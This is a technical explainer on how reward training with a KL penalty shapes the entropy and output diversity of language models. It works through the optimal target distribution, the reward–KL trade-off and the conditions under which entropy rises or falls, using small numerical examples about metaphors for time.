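# Entropy and diversity in generative models trained on a reward with a KL penalty

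## Entropy, KL divergence and reward in generative models

A generative model is a probability distribution over outputs that a computer can sample from. A language model, the most familiar kind, assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given prompt. Developers first fit the model to a large body of existing text. They then usually train it to score well on a reward, a number that something outside the model assigns to each output. This second stage makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, and it can leave a model that gives much the same answer every time. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and they measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across outputs. The effect of reward training on diversity therefore depends on how reward, KL divergence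 and entropy constrain one another.

Here π0 is the reference model, the model before reward training, and π is the trained model. All quantities are defined for a single prompt, and researchers average them over many prompts.

Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network only ever computes a distribution over the next token, but these next-token probabilities multiply into a probability for the whole output. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define a language model as a distribution over all finite strings and write the product as

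π(y) = π(y₁) × π(y₂ | y₁) × … × π(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁) × π(end | y),

where "end" is a special symbol that closes the output. If the first token has probability 0.5, the second has probability 0.4 after the first, and the end symbol then has probability 0.9, the two-token output has probability 0.18. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which shifts the next-token probabilities and through them the probability of every output at once. The total stays at one, so whatever some outputs gain, others lose.

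### Two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from human comparisons. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe the method in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person prefers. They then train the language model to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The score is continuous, so two different texts rarely tie. It is only a proxy for what people want, and people's preferences differ. Korbak and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the agreement rates between annotators were 68% and 72%.

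The other common reward is an automatic check of correctness. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which the model generates a response and a verifier assigns the reward by checking the answer or executing tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, so all correct responses receive the same reward, however different their reasoning or style. Developers use both rewards on the same systems. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF in addition to extensive training on verifiable rewards.

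### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A toy case is enough to fix the definitions. Suppose the prompt asks for a metaphor about time and only four outputs are possible.

| Output | Reference model π0 | Trained model π |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Time is a thief | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Time is a weaver | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Time is a candle | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The surprisal of an output is minus the logarithm of its probability, so rare outputs have high surprisal. Entropy is the average surprisal of a model's own outputs:

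H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The reference model π0 has an entropy of 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four outputs, and the trained model π has an entropy of 0.83 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of outputs, which is the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy. It is 3.6 for π0 and 2.3 for π. Ecologists measure species diversity in the same way, so a forest with one dominant tree species and a few rare ones scores lower than an even mixture of the same species.

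Min-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the most likely output. Here it falls from 0.92 to 0.36 nats. It can never exceed the entropy, and it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is distributed. If the most likely output has a probability of 70%, the min-entropy is the same whether the other 30% goes to one alternative or is spread over a thousand.

Cross-entropy brings in the second model. It is the average surprisal, under π0, of outputs drawn from π:

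H(π, π0) = −Σ π(y) log π0(y).

In the example it equals 1.05 nats. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, and splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives an identity on which much of the later argument rests:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π0(y)] = H(π, π0) − H(π).

Here that is 1.05 − 0.83 = 0.22 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

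KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from π0, which can differ from how much diversity it has lost. In the table, entropy fell by 0.45 nats but the divergence was only 0.22 nats, because probability moved towards an output that was already the most likely under π0, so the cross-entropy fell as well. If training had instead reversed the order of the four probabilities, giving 0.10 to the river and 0.40 to the candle, the divergence would have been 0.46 nats with no change in entropy.

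The order of the two arguments also matters. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), averages over outputs of the trained model. Forward KL, KL(π0‖π), averages over outputs of the reference model and is 0.29 nats in the example. They differ most over outputs that one model almost never produces. If training moves the candle's last 1% to the weaver, reverse KL rises only to 0.24 nats, whereas forward KL becomes infinite. Reverse KL is large when training makes a very rare output common. Raising an output's probability from one in a million under π0 to a half under π adds a term of about 6.6 nats. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalise divergence from a reference model, usually with reverse KL. This penalty discourages a model from producing text that the reference model would hardly ever write, but does much less to stop it from losing outputs that the reference model did produce.

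For a real language model, the sum in the definition runs over infinitely many strings, and Amini and colleagues note that one cannot in general expect to compute it exactly. Practitioners estimate it by sampling outputs from π, adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens under each model, and averaging the difference. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at every step of a sampled output and summing the results. Their estimator never has higher variance than the simple one.

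### Tokens, outputs and meanings

In the literature on language models, "entropy" refers to at least three quantities. The easiest to compute, and one that training papers often track, is the entropy of the next-token distribution at a single step. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this "policy entropy". A high value means that several continuations are plausible at that point. The value also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution, as the definition in *ARES* (2025) makes explicit. Values computed at different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

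The chain rule connects these steps to the whole output. The entropy of the output equals the sum of the next-token entropies along the way, averaged over outputs drawn from the model:

H(π) = E[H₁ + H₂ + … ].

KL divergence adds up over tokens in the same way. Output entropy can be very large even when the model is nearly certain of each token. At 0.3 nats per token, the model has an effective choice of 1.35 tokens at each step, yet over 500 tokens the output entropy is 150 nats, which corresponds to roughly 10⁶⁵ outputs. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that longer sentences tend to contribute more entropy. A model that learns to write longer answers may therefore gain output entropy while its entropy per token falls.

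Most of those 10⁶⁵ outputs may have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues therefore add the probabilities of all texts that share a meaning and take the entropy of the result. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats. The entropy over the two meanings, which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.33 nats. The remaining 0.6 nats or so comes from variation in wording within a meaning. Grouping outputs either lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged.

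Deciding which texts to group together is the hard part. Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers and use a smaller language model to judge whether each of two answers implies the other. They checked the method against 300 generations labelled by hand, and the judgements were right in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Solutions to mathematics problems are simpler to group because one can use their final answers, though this treats two quite different proofs of the same result as one output.

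A model could answer a request for a metaphor about time with a thousand equally likely sentences that all compare time to a river. Its output entropy would be log 1000, or 6.9 nats, but its entropy over ideas would be zero. Real models come close to this. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to this prompt from each of 25 models. They found that the models converged on the same core ideas in different words, with one large group of responses comparing time to a river and a smaller group comparing it to a weaver.

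Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each of 750 responses compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the claim that the responses form two groups, because they find one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, but they do not dispute the concentration. Neither study has a human baseline, and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so we cannot tell from these results whether the models are narrower than people.

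The same experiments suggest that diversity measured by embeddings can rise without a clear increase in the number of distinct ideas. Embeddings, which many studies use to judge diversity, are numerical representations of texts that lie close together when the texts are similar. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the effective number of directions in which one model's embedded responses varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9, averaged over twelve topics. The effective number of distinct ideas went from 3.34 to 3.99, a change they could not distinguish from chance.

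Entropy per token is an even more indirect guide to diversity. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that first-token entropy and the diversity of meaning and style all fell during reward training, which is consistent with the measures moving together. But *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) finds that fine-tuning nearly triples the sensitivity of semantic diversity to entropy per token. The same entropy per token may therefore correspond to different levels of semantic diversity before and after fine-tuning.

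### Why reward alone is not enough

The expected reward of a model, Σ π(y) r(y), is a weighted average of the rewards of individual outputs, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A model reaches that maximum only by putting all its probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie, however small the difference in reward between the top and the rest. Suppose "Time is a thief" has a reward of 0.91 and each of the other three metaphors has a reward of 0.90. The reference model then has an expected reward of 0.903, while a model that always writes "Time is a thief" reaches the maximum of 0.910. Full maximisation adds only 0.007 to the expected reward, but it reduces entropy from 1.28 nats to zero and eliminates three metaphors that were almost as good.

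Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two better-known problems, poor exploration and a flawed reward. Poor exploration can make collapse worse but does not cause it, since the optimum would be the same if training sampled every possible sequence evenly. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to a model that produces only the single best text, though this may not be a defect when a user wants just one good translation. Korbak and colleagues also cite published reports of falling fluency and diversity under reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

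A pass-or-fail reward also does not encourage diversity, because it gives every correct output the same score. A model that always repeats one correct solution earns the maximum reward, as does a model that spreads its probability over all of them.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0),

where the penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward charged for each nat of divergence. In the example, a model that always writes "Time is a thief" has a divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. Its extra 0.007 of reward covers that charge only if β is below about 0.006. At any positive β some distribution between the two extremes does better than either. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of such a target distribution from the work of approximating it, because each can fail without the other. Three questions follow: which distribution the penalised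 objective selects, how much entropy that distribution has, and whether training actually reaches it.

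## How the reward and the KL penalty determine the target distribution

The penalised objective J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0) has a single best distribution, and a short formula gives it:

π_β(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The target distribution weights each output's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Dividing by Z, the sum of these weighted probabilities over all outputs, makes the probabilities sum to one. Halving β has the same effect on the target as doubling every reward, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

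### Why the target is the unique optimum

Both terms are averages over outputs of the trained model, so they fit under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y))].

The bracket is the output's reward minus a charge for having become more likely than it was under π0. An output that has become less likely earns a refund instead. Now write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and merge the two logarithms:

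J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator inside the logarithm is Z π_β(y), by the definition of the target. Moving Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β, so the target is the only maximiser and the maximum is β log Z. The divergence in this identity is from π to the target, whereas the penalty uses the divergence from π to the reference model.

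*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses this identity to explain what training does. Since log Z does not depend on the network's parameters, the gradient of J is −β times the gradient of KL(π‖π_β). Raising J is therefore the same as moving π closer to the target π_β, and the training algorithm never has to calculate Z.

The optimum also has a more intuitive explanation. Korbak and colleagues note that the bracketed term, the reward minus the KL penalty, can be treated as a reward that changes whenever the model changes. At the target distribution, this term equals β log Z for every output. A highly rewarded output has become so much more likely that its larger penalty cancels its advantage, so shifting a little probability from one output to another does not improve the objective.

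The proof assumes that Z is finite, which is always true if rewards have an upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, points out that most reward models have no such limit by construction. If rewards under π0 followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, Z would be infinite for every β up to 1 and the objective would have no maximum. Capping output length avoids this problem by making the number of possible outputs finite. The network may also be unable to represent the target exactly, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. The optimum is then the distribution with the lowest KL(π‖π_β) among those the network can represent.

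### A worked example

The four metaphors about time from the earlier example have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If their rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, then at β = 1 the products π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) are 1.087, 0.738, 0.330 and 0.100. These sum to Z = 2.255, so the river metaphor's probability under the target distribution is 1.087/2.255, or 0.482. The table gives the target distribution at three values of β.

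| Distribution | River | Thief | Weaver | Candle | Average reward | KL from π0 (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.770 | 0 | 1.280 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.482 | 0.327 | 0.146 | 0.044 | 0.850 | 0.037 | 1.137 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.782 | 0.216 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.977 | 0.441 | 0.539 |
| Target, β = 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.0004 |

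Entropy falls from row to row in this example, where the output with the highest reward is also the most likely one under π0, but it can rise with a different reward function.

We can check the identity at β = 0.1, where β log Z is 0.933. A model that always writes about the river has a reward of 1 and a divergence of log(1/0.4), or 0.916 nats, so it scores 1 − 0.0916 = 0.908. This is 0.025 less than β log Z, and the difference equals β times the model's divergence from the target, 0.1 × log(1/0.782).

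The thief gains probability relative to π0 at β = 1 but loses it at β = 0.1, although its reward of 0.9 is well above the reference average. Dividing the target formula by π0(y) shows that an output gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z. This threshold rises from 0.813 to 0.933 as β falls from 1 to 0.1, and the thief's reward lies between the two. A weak penalty can therefore make a good output less likely than it was under π0, because more of the probability goes to a better output.

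Comparing two outputs removes Z altogether. GX-Chen and colleagues write the log-ratio of their target probabilities as

log [π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂)] = log [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

At β = 0.1, the river's reward advantage of 0.1 adds one nat to its log-odds against the thief, so the odds rise from 1.33 to 3.62. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the same advantage would multiply the odds by about 10⁴³. They tested the formula in a small simulation with two groups of outputs. One group had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under π0, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference switches to the rarer, higher-reward group once β falls below 0.132, and the trained distribution switched somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

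One can also sample from the target without training anything. To do this, one draws an output from π0, keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise discards it and draws again. At β = 0.1 this procedure keeps every river, 37% of thieves, 0.7% of weavers and about one candle in 22,000. It accepts 51% of draws overall, and the accepted outputs follow the distribution in the second-last row of the table. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering as the simplest way to simulate such a distribution at generation time.

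The same procedure gives the target at both extremes of β. As β grows, the factor approaches 1 for every output, so almost nothing is discarded and the target approaches π0. As β approaches zero, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions as under π0. If those outputs have a combined probability p under π0, the divergence approaches log(1/p), here 0.916 nats. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, even the smallest positive β selects the distribution over them that is closest to π0. Whether a given β counts as small depends on the gaps between rewards. At β = 0.01, the gap of 0.1 between river and thief is ten times β, and the thief has a probability of only about 3 in 100,000.

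The exponential form is specific to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if the penalty is the forward divergence KL(π0‖π), the optimum is β π0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with β = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.758, 0.196, 0.036 and 0.009. The candle's probability is almost 1%, compared with 9 in a million under the reverse penalty, because the forward KL would be infinite if that probability were zero.

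### A penalty, a budget or a required reward

A developer could also limit the KL divergence from π0 and maximize the average reward within that limit, or fix the average reward and minimize the divergence from π0. The solutions to both problems belong to the same family of distributions π_β, and one equation is enough to prove it.

Apply the identity for J first to an arbitrary distribution π and then to π_β, subtract, and divide by β. The terms in log Z cancel, leaving

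KL(π‖π0) = KL(π_β‖π0) + KL(π‖π_β) + (E_π[r] − E_{π_β}[r])/β.

Suppose first that π has the same average reward as the target. The last term vanishes, and

KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖π_β) + KL(π_β‖π0).

Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, calls this an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in the role of squared distance. The distributions with a given average reward form a flat surface, and π_β is the foot of the perpendicular from π0 to that surface. Any other distribution π on the surface diverges from π0 by exactly KL(π‖π_β) more than π_β does, so the target has the least divergence of any distribution with its average reward. A distribution with a higher average reward also diverges more than π_β, because the last term of the general equation is then positive. The target is therefore the closest distribution to π0 whether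 the developer requires exactly that average reward or at least that much.

For the budget problem, suppose instead that π diverges from π0 by no more than the target does. Then the last term of the equation must be zero or negative, so π's average reward is at most the target's, and the two are equal only if π is the target. Mroueh gives the solution in this form, replacing β with the multiplier, which is chosen so that the divergence equals the budget.

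The trained model in the earlier table of metaphors, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, is outside the family, and its divergence is larger than necessary for its average reward. Under the present rewards, its average reward is 0.925 and its divergence is 0.216 nats. The target with the same average reward has β ≈ 0.34, probabilities of about 0.593, 0.331, 0.068 and 0.008, and a divergence of 0.173 nats. By the Pythagorean identity, the difference of 0.043 nats is the trained model's divergence from that target. A target with the same divergence as the trained model, 0.216 nats, has β ≈ 0.28 and a higher average reward of 0.938.

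The target with reward 0.925 also has higher entropy than the trained model (0.90 nats against 0.83), but the identity does not guarantee this. It guarantees only that the target has the least divergence.

In the example, budgets from 0 to 0.916 nats and required rewards from 0.770 to 1 cover the whole family, which reaches the ends of these ranges only in the limit. Any budget beyond 0.916 nats goes unused because the model already has the maximum reward. The three problems differ in what the developer knows beforehand. A developer who fixes β learns the divergence only from the result, and rescaling the reward changes the divergence that a given β produces.

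With many prompts, Mroueh's budget limits the average divergence over prompts, and all prompts share one multiplier. The divergence is zero for a prompt whose possible outputs all have the same reward, and it may be large for a prompt whose outputs differ greatly in reward.

### The slope of the reward–KL curve

As β falls from infinity to zero, the average reward and the divergence of the target trace out a curve. Its shape is easier to derive with η = 1/β, which measures how strongly the reward acts on the distribution. Differentiating the target formula with respect to η gives

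dπ_β(y)/dη = π_β(y) [r(y) − E_{π_β}[r]].

Each output's probability thus grows or shrinks at a relative rate equal to the difference between its reward and the current average. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over outputs gives the rate at which average reward rises:

dE_{π_β}[r]/dη = Var(r),

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the current target. For the divergence, start from KL(π_β‖π0) = η E_{π_β}[r] − log Z, which follows from taking the logarithm of the target formula and averaging. The derivative of log Z is E_{π_β}[r], so two terms cancel and

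dKL/dη = η Var(r).

Average reward and KL divergence both rise with η as long as the reward varies among the outputs that π0 can produce. Dividing the rate for reward by the rate for divergence gives 1/η, which is β. The coefficient that the developer chose is therefore the exact slope of the curve of reward against divergence at the optimum. At β = 1, a further 0.001 nats of divergence adds about 0.001 to the average reward, and at β = 0.1 it adds about 0.0001.

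The curve is concave because its slope, β, falls as the divergence grows. No model can lie above the curve, because it gives the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence. The slope is very steep near π0, where the gain in reward is proportional to η and the divergence is proportional to η². The gain there therefore grows with the square root of the divergence, a relation that also appears in general bounds on reward.

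The variance of the reward under the target also explains why progress slows. In the example, it is 0.100 under π0, 0.062 at β = 1 and 0.002 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, nearly all the probability is on the river and the thief, whose rewards are almost equal, so there is little reward left to gain.

### What the target implies for each token

The formula describes whole outputs, but a language model has to choose one token at a time. Define the value of an unfinished text as

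V(prefix) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β) | prefix],

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model would complete the text. For the empty prefix this is β log Z. Dividing the target probability of one prefix by that of a shorter one shows that the target's next-token distribution is

π_β(token | prefix) = π0(token | prefix) exp([V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)]/β).

This has the same form as before, with the change in value replacing the reward. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes the general property behind it. When a decision has several steps, the value of the later steps serves as the utility of the earlier ones. That value is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward worth as much as continuing with the choice and paying the information cost.

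Suppose a reference model starts its output with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. Every continuation of A has a reward of 0.8. Half of the continuations of B have a reward of 1 and the other half 0.4, for an average of 0.7. At β = 1, the value of B is 0.744, below A's 0.8, and the target gives B a probability of 0.49. At β = 0.1, the value of B is 0.931, and its probability rises to 0.79. When the penalty is weak, the target can shift most of B's probability to its high-reward continuations, so B becomes more likely than A even though its average reward under the reference model is lower.

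Neither V nor Z is practical to compute for a real language model, since both depend on every possible continuation. Very rare outputs can dominate them. Suppose one output has a reward of 1 and a probability of one in a million under π0, and all others have a reward of 0. At β = 0.05, the target gives that output a probability of 99.8%, but a training run that samples 10,000 outputs from π0 has only about a 1% chance of including it at all. A finite amount of training may therefore end far from the optimal distribution.

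### Origins of the formula

The exponential form was well established long before anyone applied it to language models. Csiszar credits Kullback with showing that minimising KL divergence is basic to the information-theoretic approach to statistics, and points to Jaynes for its use in statistical physics, where it takes the form of maximising entropy. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose, among all distributions with the required averages, the one with the highest entropy. This is the special case of minimising KL divergence where the reference distribution is uniform. If π0 gives each of N outputs the same probability, then KL(π‖π0) = log N − H(π), so minimising the divergence maximises the entropy. The result is the distribution physicists use for a system at a fixed temperature, with minus the reward as the energy and β as the temperature.

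Csiszar's contribution was to treat the problem geometrically, without Lagrange multipliers, and for infinite sets of outcomes. He allows several averages to be fixed at once, and the exponent is then a weighted sum of the corresponding functions. He also gives an example with infinitely many constraints where the Pythagorean identity fails, but the identity holds for a single constraint on average reward.

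The expression for the maximum, β log Z, is usually called the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula. The bibliography *Large deviation theory* lists the series of papers by the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan under 1975 and 1976. Varadhan (2008), in *Large Deviations*, states the formula as follows, here in the notation for rewards:

log E_π0[exp(r/β)] = max over π of {E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖π0)}.

Varadhan studies the probability of rare averages, which gives the target a meaning that doesn't depend on training. By Sanov's theorem, which he also explains, the probability that a large batch of n outputs from π0 has the composition π is roughly exp(−n KL(π‖π0)). The probability that a batch of 100 metaphors from the reference model has an average reward of 0.925 is on the order of e⁻¹⁷. Such a batch would most likely resemble the target with β ≈ 0.34, because that is the most probable composition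 with that average.

Ortega and Braun (2012) applied the same trade-off to decision-making in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. Their decision-maker weighs expected utility against the cost of processing information. As β approaches zero, that cost is ignored and the decision-maker simply maximises expected utility. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) summarises a later version by Ortega and Stocker, in which the temperature is the Lagrange multiplier for the cost of acquiring information.

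For sequence models, Korbak and colleagues trace the penalised objective to two papers by Jaques and colleagues. The 2017 paper called the method "conservative fine-tuning", and the 2019 paper applied it to dialogue under the name KL-control. RLHF later adopted the same objective. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, in which one specifies a target distribution and then trains a model to approximate it. A fixed reward and a reverse KL penalty produce the exponential target, and a developer who wants a different distribution can specify it directly.

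## When raising the reward lowers entropy

In the four-metaphor example, entropy fell each time the penalty weakened. The objective does not guarantee this, because the KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) shows. The rest of the penalty favours outputs that are already likely under π0, and in many cases so does the reward. The trained model's entropy equals its cross-entropy with π0 minus its divergence from π0, so training lowers entropy unless the cross-entropy rises by at least as much as the divergence.

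The simplest case is a uniform reference model, for which the cross-entropy never changes. Each nat of divergence then lowers the entropy by exactly one nat and divides the effective number of outputs by e. If the reference model gives four metaphors equal probability, a divergence of 0.5 nats reduces the effective number from 4 to 2.4, whatever the rewards are. Language models are far from uniform over texts, so in practice the cross-entropy changes too.

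### The derivative of entropy

How entropy responds to a weaker penalty is easiest to see with η = 1/β. The cross-entropy is the average of −log π0(y) over outputs of the target distribution, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a rule for all such averages. For any fixed function g of the output,

dE[g]/dη = Cov(g, r),

with both the average and the covariance taken under π_β. The average rises if g tends to be high where the reward is high. Setting g = −log π0 shows that the cross-entropy changes at the rate −Cov(r, log π0). The divergence grows at the rate η Var(r), as the previous section derived and as *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) also proves. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives

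dH/dη = −η Var(r) − Cov(r, log π0).

Because log π_β equals log π0 + ηr minus a constant, the right-hand side also equals −Cov(r, log π_β). Entropy therefore falls exactly when, under the current target, more likely outputs tend to have higher rewards. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives the same derivative for a model of training with verifiable rewards.

The variance term is never positive. Weakening the penalty moves probability towards outputs with higher reward, so this term lowers entropy as long as the target still produces outputs with different rewards. The covariance term lowers entropy further if the reward favours outputs that were already likely under π0, and raises it if the reward favours rare ones.

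In the four-metaphor example at β = 1, the covariance term is −0.083, larger in magnitude than the other term, −0.062. Entropy falls by 0.143 nats from the reference model π0 to the target at β = 1. The divergence accounts for 0.037 nats of this, about a quarter, and a fall in cross-entropy accounts for the rest. If the order of the four rewards is reversed, so that the candle gets 1 and the river gets 0, the target at β = 1 has an entropy of 1.361 nats, above the reference model's 1.280.

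If outputs that are more likely under π0 never have lower rewards than less likely ones, the covariance cannot be negative under any distribution, so entropy never rises between π0 and the limit of β = 0. Entropy also falls wherever the standard deviation of r/β exceeds that of log π0, both measured under the current target. The variance term is then larger than the covariance term, because the magnitude of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

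Whether a real reward favours likely outputs is an empirical question. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to prefer responses with higher likelihood under base models, even when the responses are equally correct. Other things being equal, a reward learned from such annotators would covary positively with log π0. For automatic checks, the sign of the covariance probably depends on the difficulty of the problem, since the most common answer is usually right on easy problems and may well be wrong on hard ones. Length can also change the sign. Each additional token lowers the probability of a text, so a reward that favours long answers will tend to favour rare ones and may raise the entropy over whole outputs without adding new ideas.

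### When the best output is rare

Suppose there are only two outputs. The common one has a probability of 0.9 under π0 and a reward of 0, and the rare one has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. Write p for the rare output's probability under the target. Both terms of the derivative then contain the factor p(1 − p), and

dH/dη = p(1 − p)(log 9 − η).

Entropy rises until η reaches log 9, or 2.197, and falls from there on.

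| β | Probability of rare output | Cross-entropy (nats) | KL from π0 (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.100 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.615 | 0.073 | 0.542 |
| 0.455 | 0.500 | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.693 |
| 0.228 | 0.900 | 2.083 | 1.758 | 0.325 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.302 | 2.298 | 0.004 |

At β = 0.455 the two outputs are equally likely and entropy is at its maximum of log 2. At β = 0.228 their probabilities are swapped relative to the reference model π0, so the target has the same entropy as π0 even though the KL divergence between them is 1.76 nats. The target has less entropy than π0 only when β is below 0.228. A KL-penalised reward therefore tends to reduce entropy under the conditions above, but does not do so for every reward and every β.

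The table also shows that the penalty can keep entropy low. In this example, any increase in β above 0.455 reduces entropy, because it pulls the target back towards a reference model that is concentrated on one output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the maximisation of expected reward and argues that KL regularisation "merely opposes this pressure". This is a fair description of what happens as β approaches zero, but not of this example when β is above 0.455.

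Liu calls the temporary rise an "entropy bump" and shows when it occurs: entropy rises before it collapses if and only if the covariance of reward and log-probability is negative under the reference model. This condition determines only which way entropy moves first, because the covariance changes as the distribution does. Suppose a reference model gives an adequate answer with probability 0.90, a bad one with probability 0.08 and an excellent one with probability 0.02, with rewards of 0.9, 0 and 1. The covariance is positive at the start, and entropy falls from 0.375 to 0.158 nats as the bad answer disappears. Entropy then climbs to 0.693 nats at β ≈ 0.026, where the excellent answer becomes as likely as the adequate one, before falling to zero. Measuring entropy at a single value of β would therefore reveal little about how it changes.

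### Graded rewards

When β is small, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, as shown earlier, a reward gap of 0.1 changes the probability ratio by a factor of 10⁴³. If two outputs are equally likely under π0, their rewards must differ by less than 0.0023 to keep the ratio under the target below ten to one. A reward model with continuous scores will seldom give two different texts scores that close.

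Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leaves the target distribution exponentially sensitive to gaps in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target is then proportional to exp(reward / bonus coefficient). A KL penalty gives the same target when the reference model is uniform.

When the two outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, they have equal probability under the target at only one value of the penalty coefficient:

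β = (r₂ − r₁) / (log π0(y₁) − log π0(y₂)).

The balancing value of β is positive only if the rarer output has the higher reward. It is 1/log 9, or 0.455, in the two-output table and about 0.132 in the simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues described earlier. As β falls below 0.132 in that simulation, the rarer group quickly becomes much more likely than the other group. It is ten times as likely at β ≈ 0.06 and about e²⁴⁸ times as likely at β = 0.001. A developer could tune β to balance one pair of outputs, but the same β would leave most other pairs unbalanced. All good outputs would be equally likely at once only if their rewards rose with rarity, by exactly β for each extra nat of surprisal under π0. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards to satisfy this condition.

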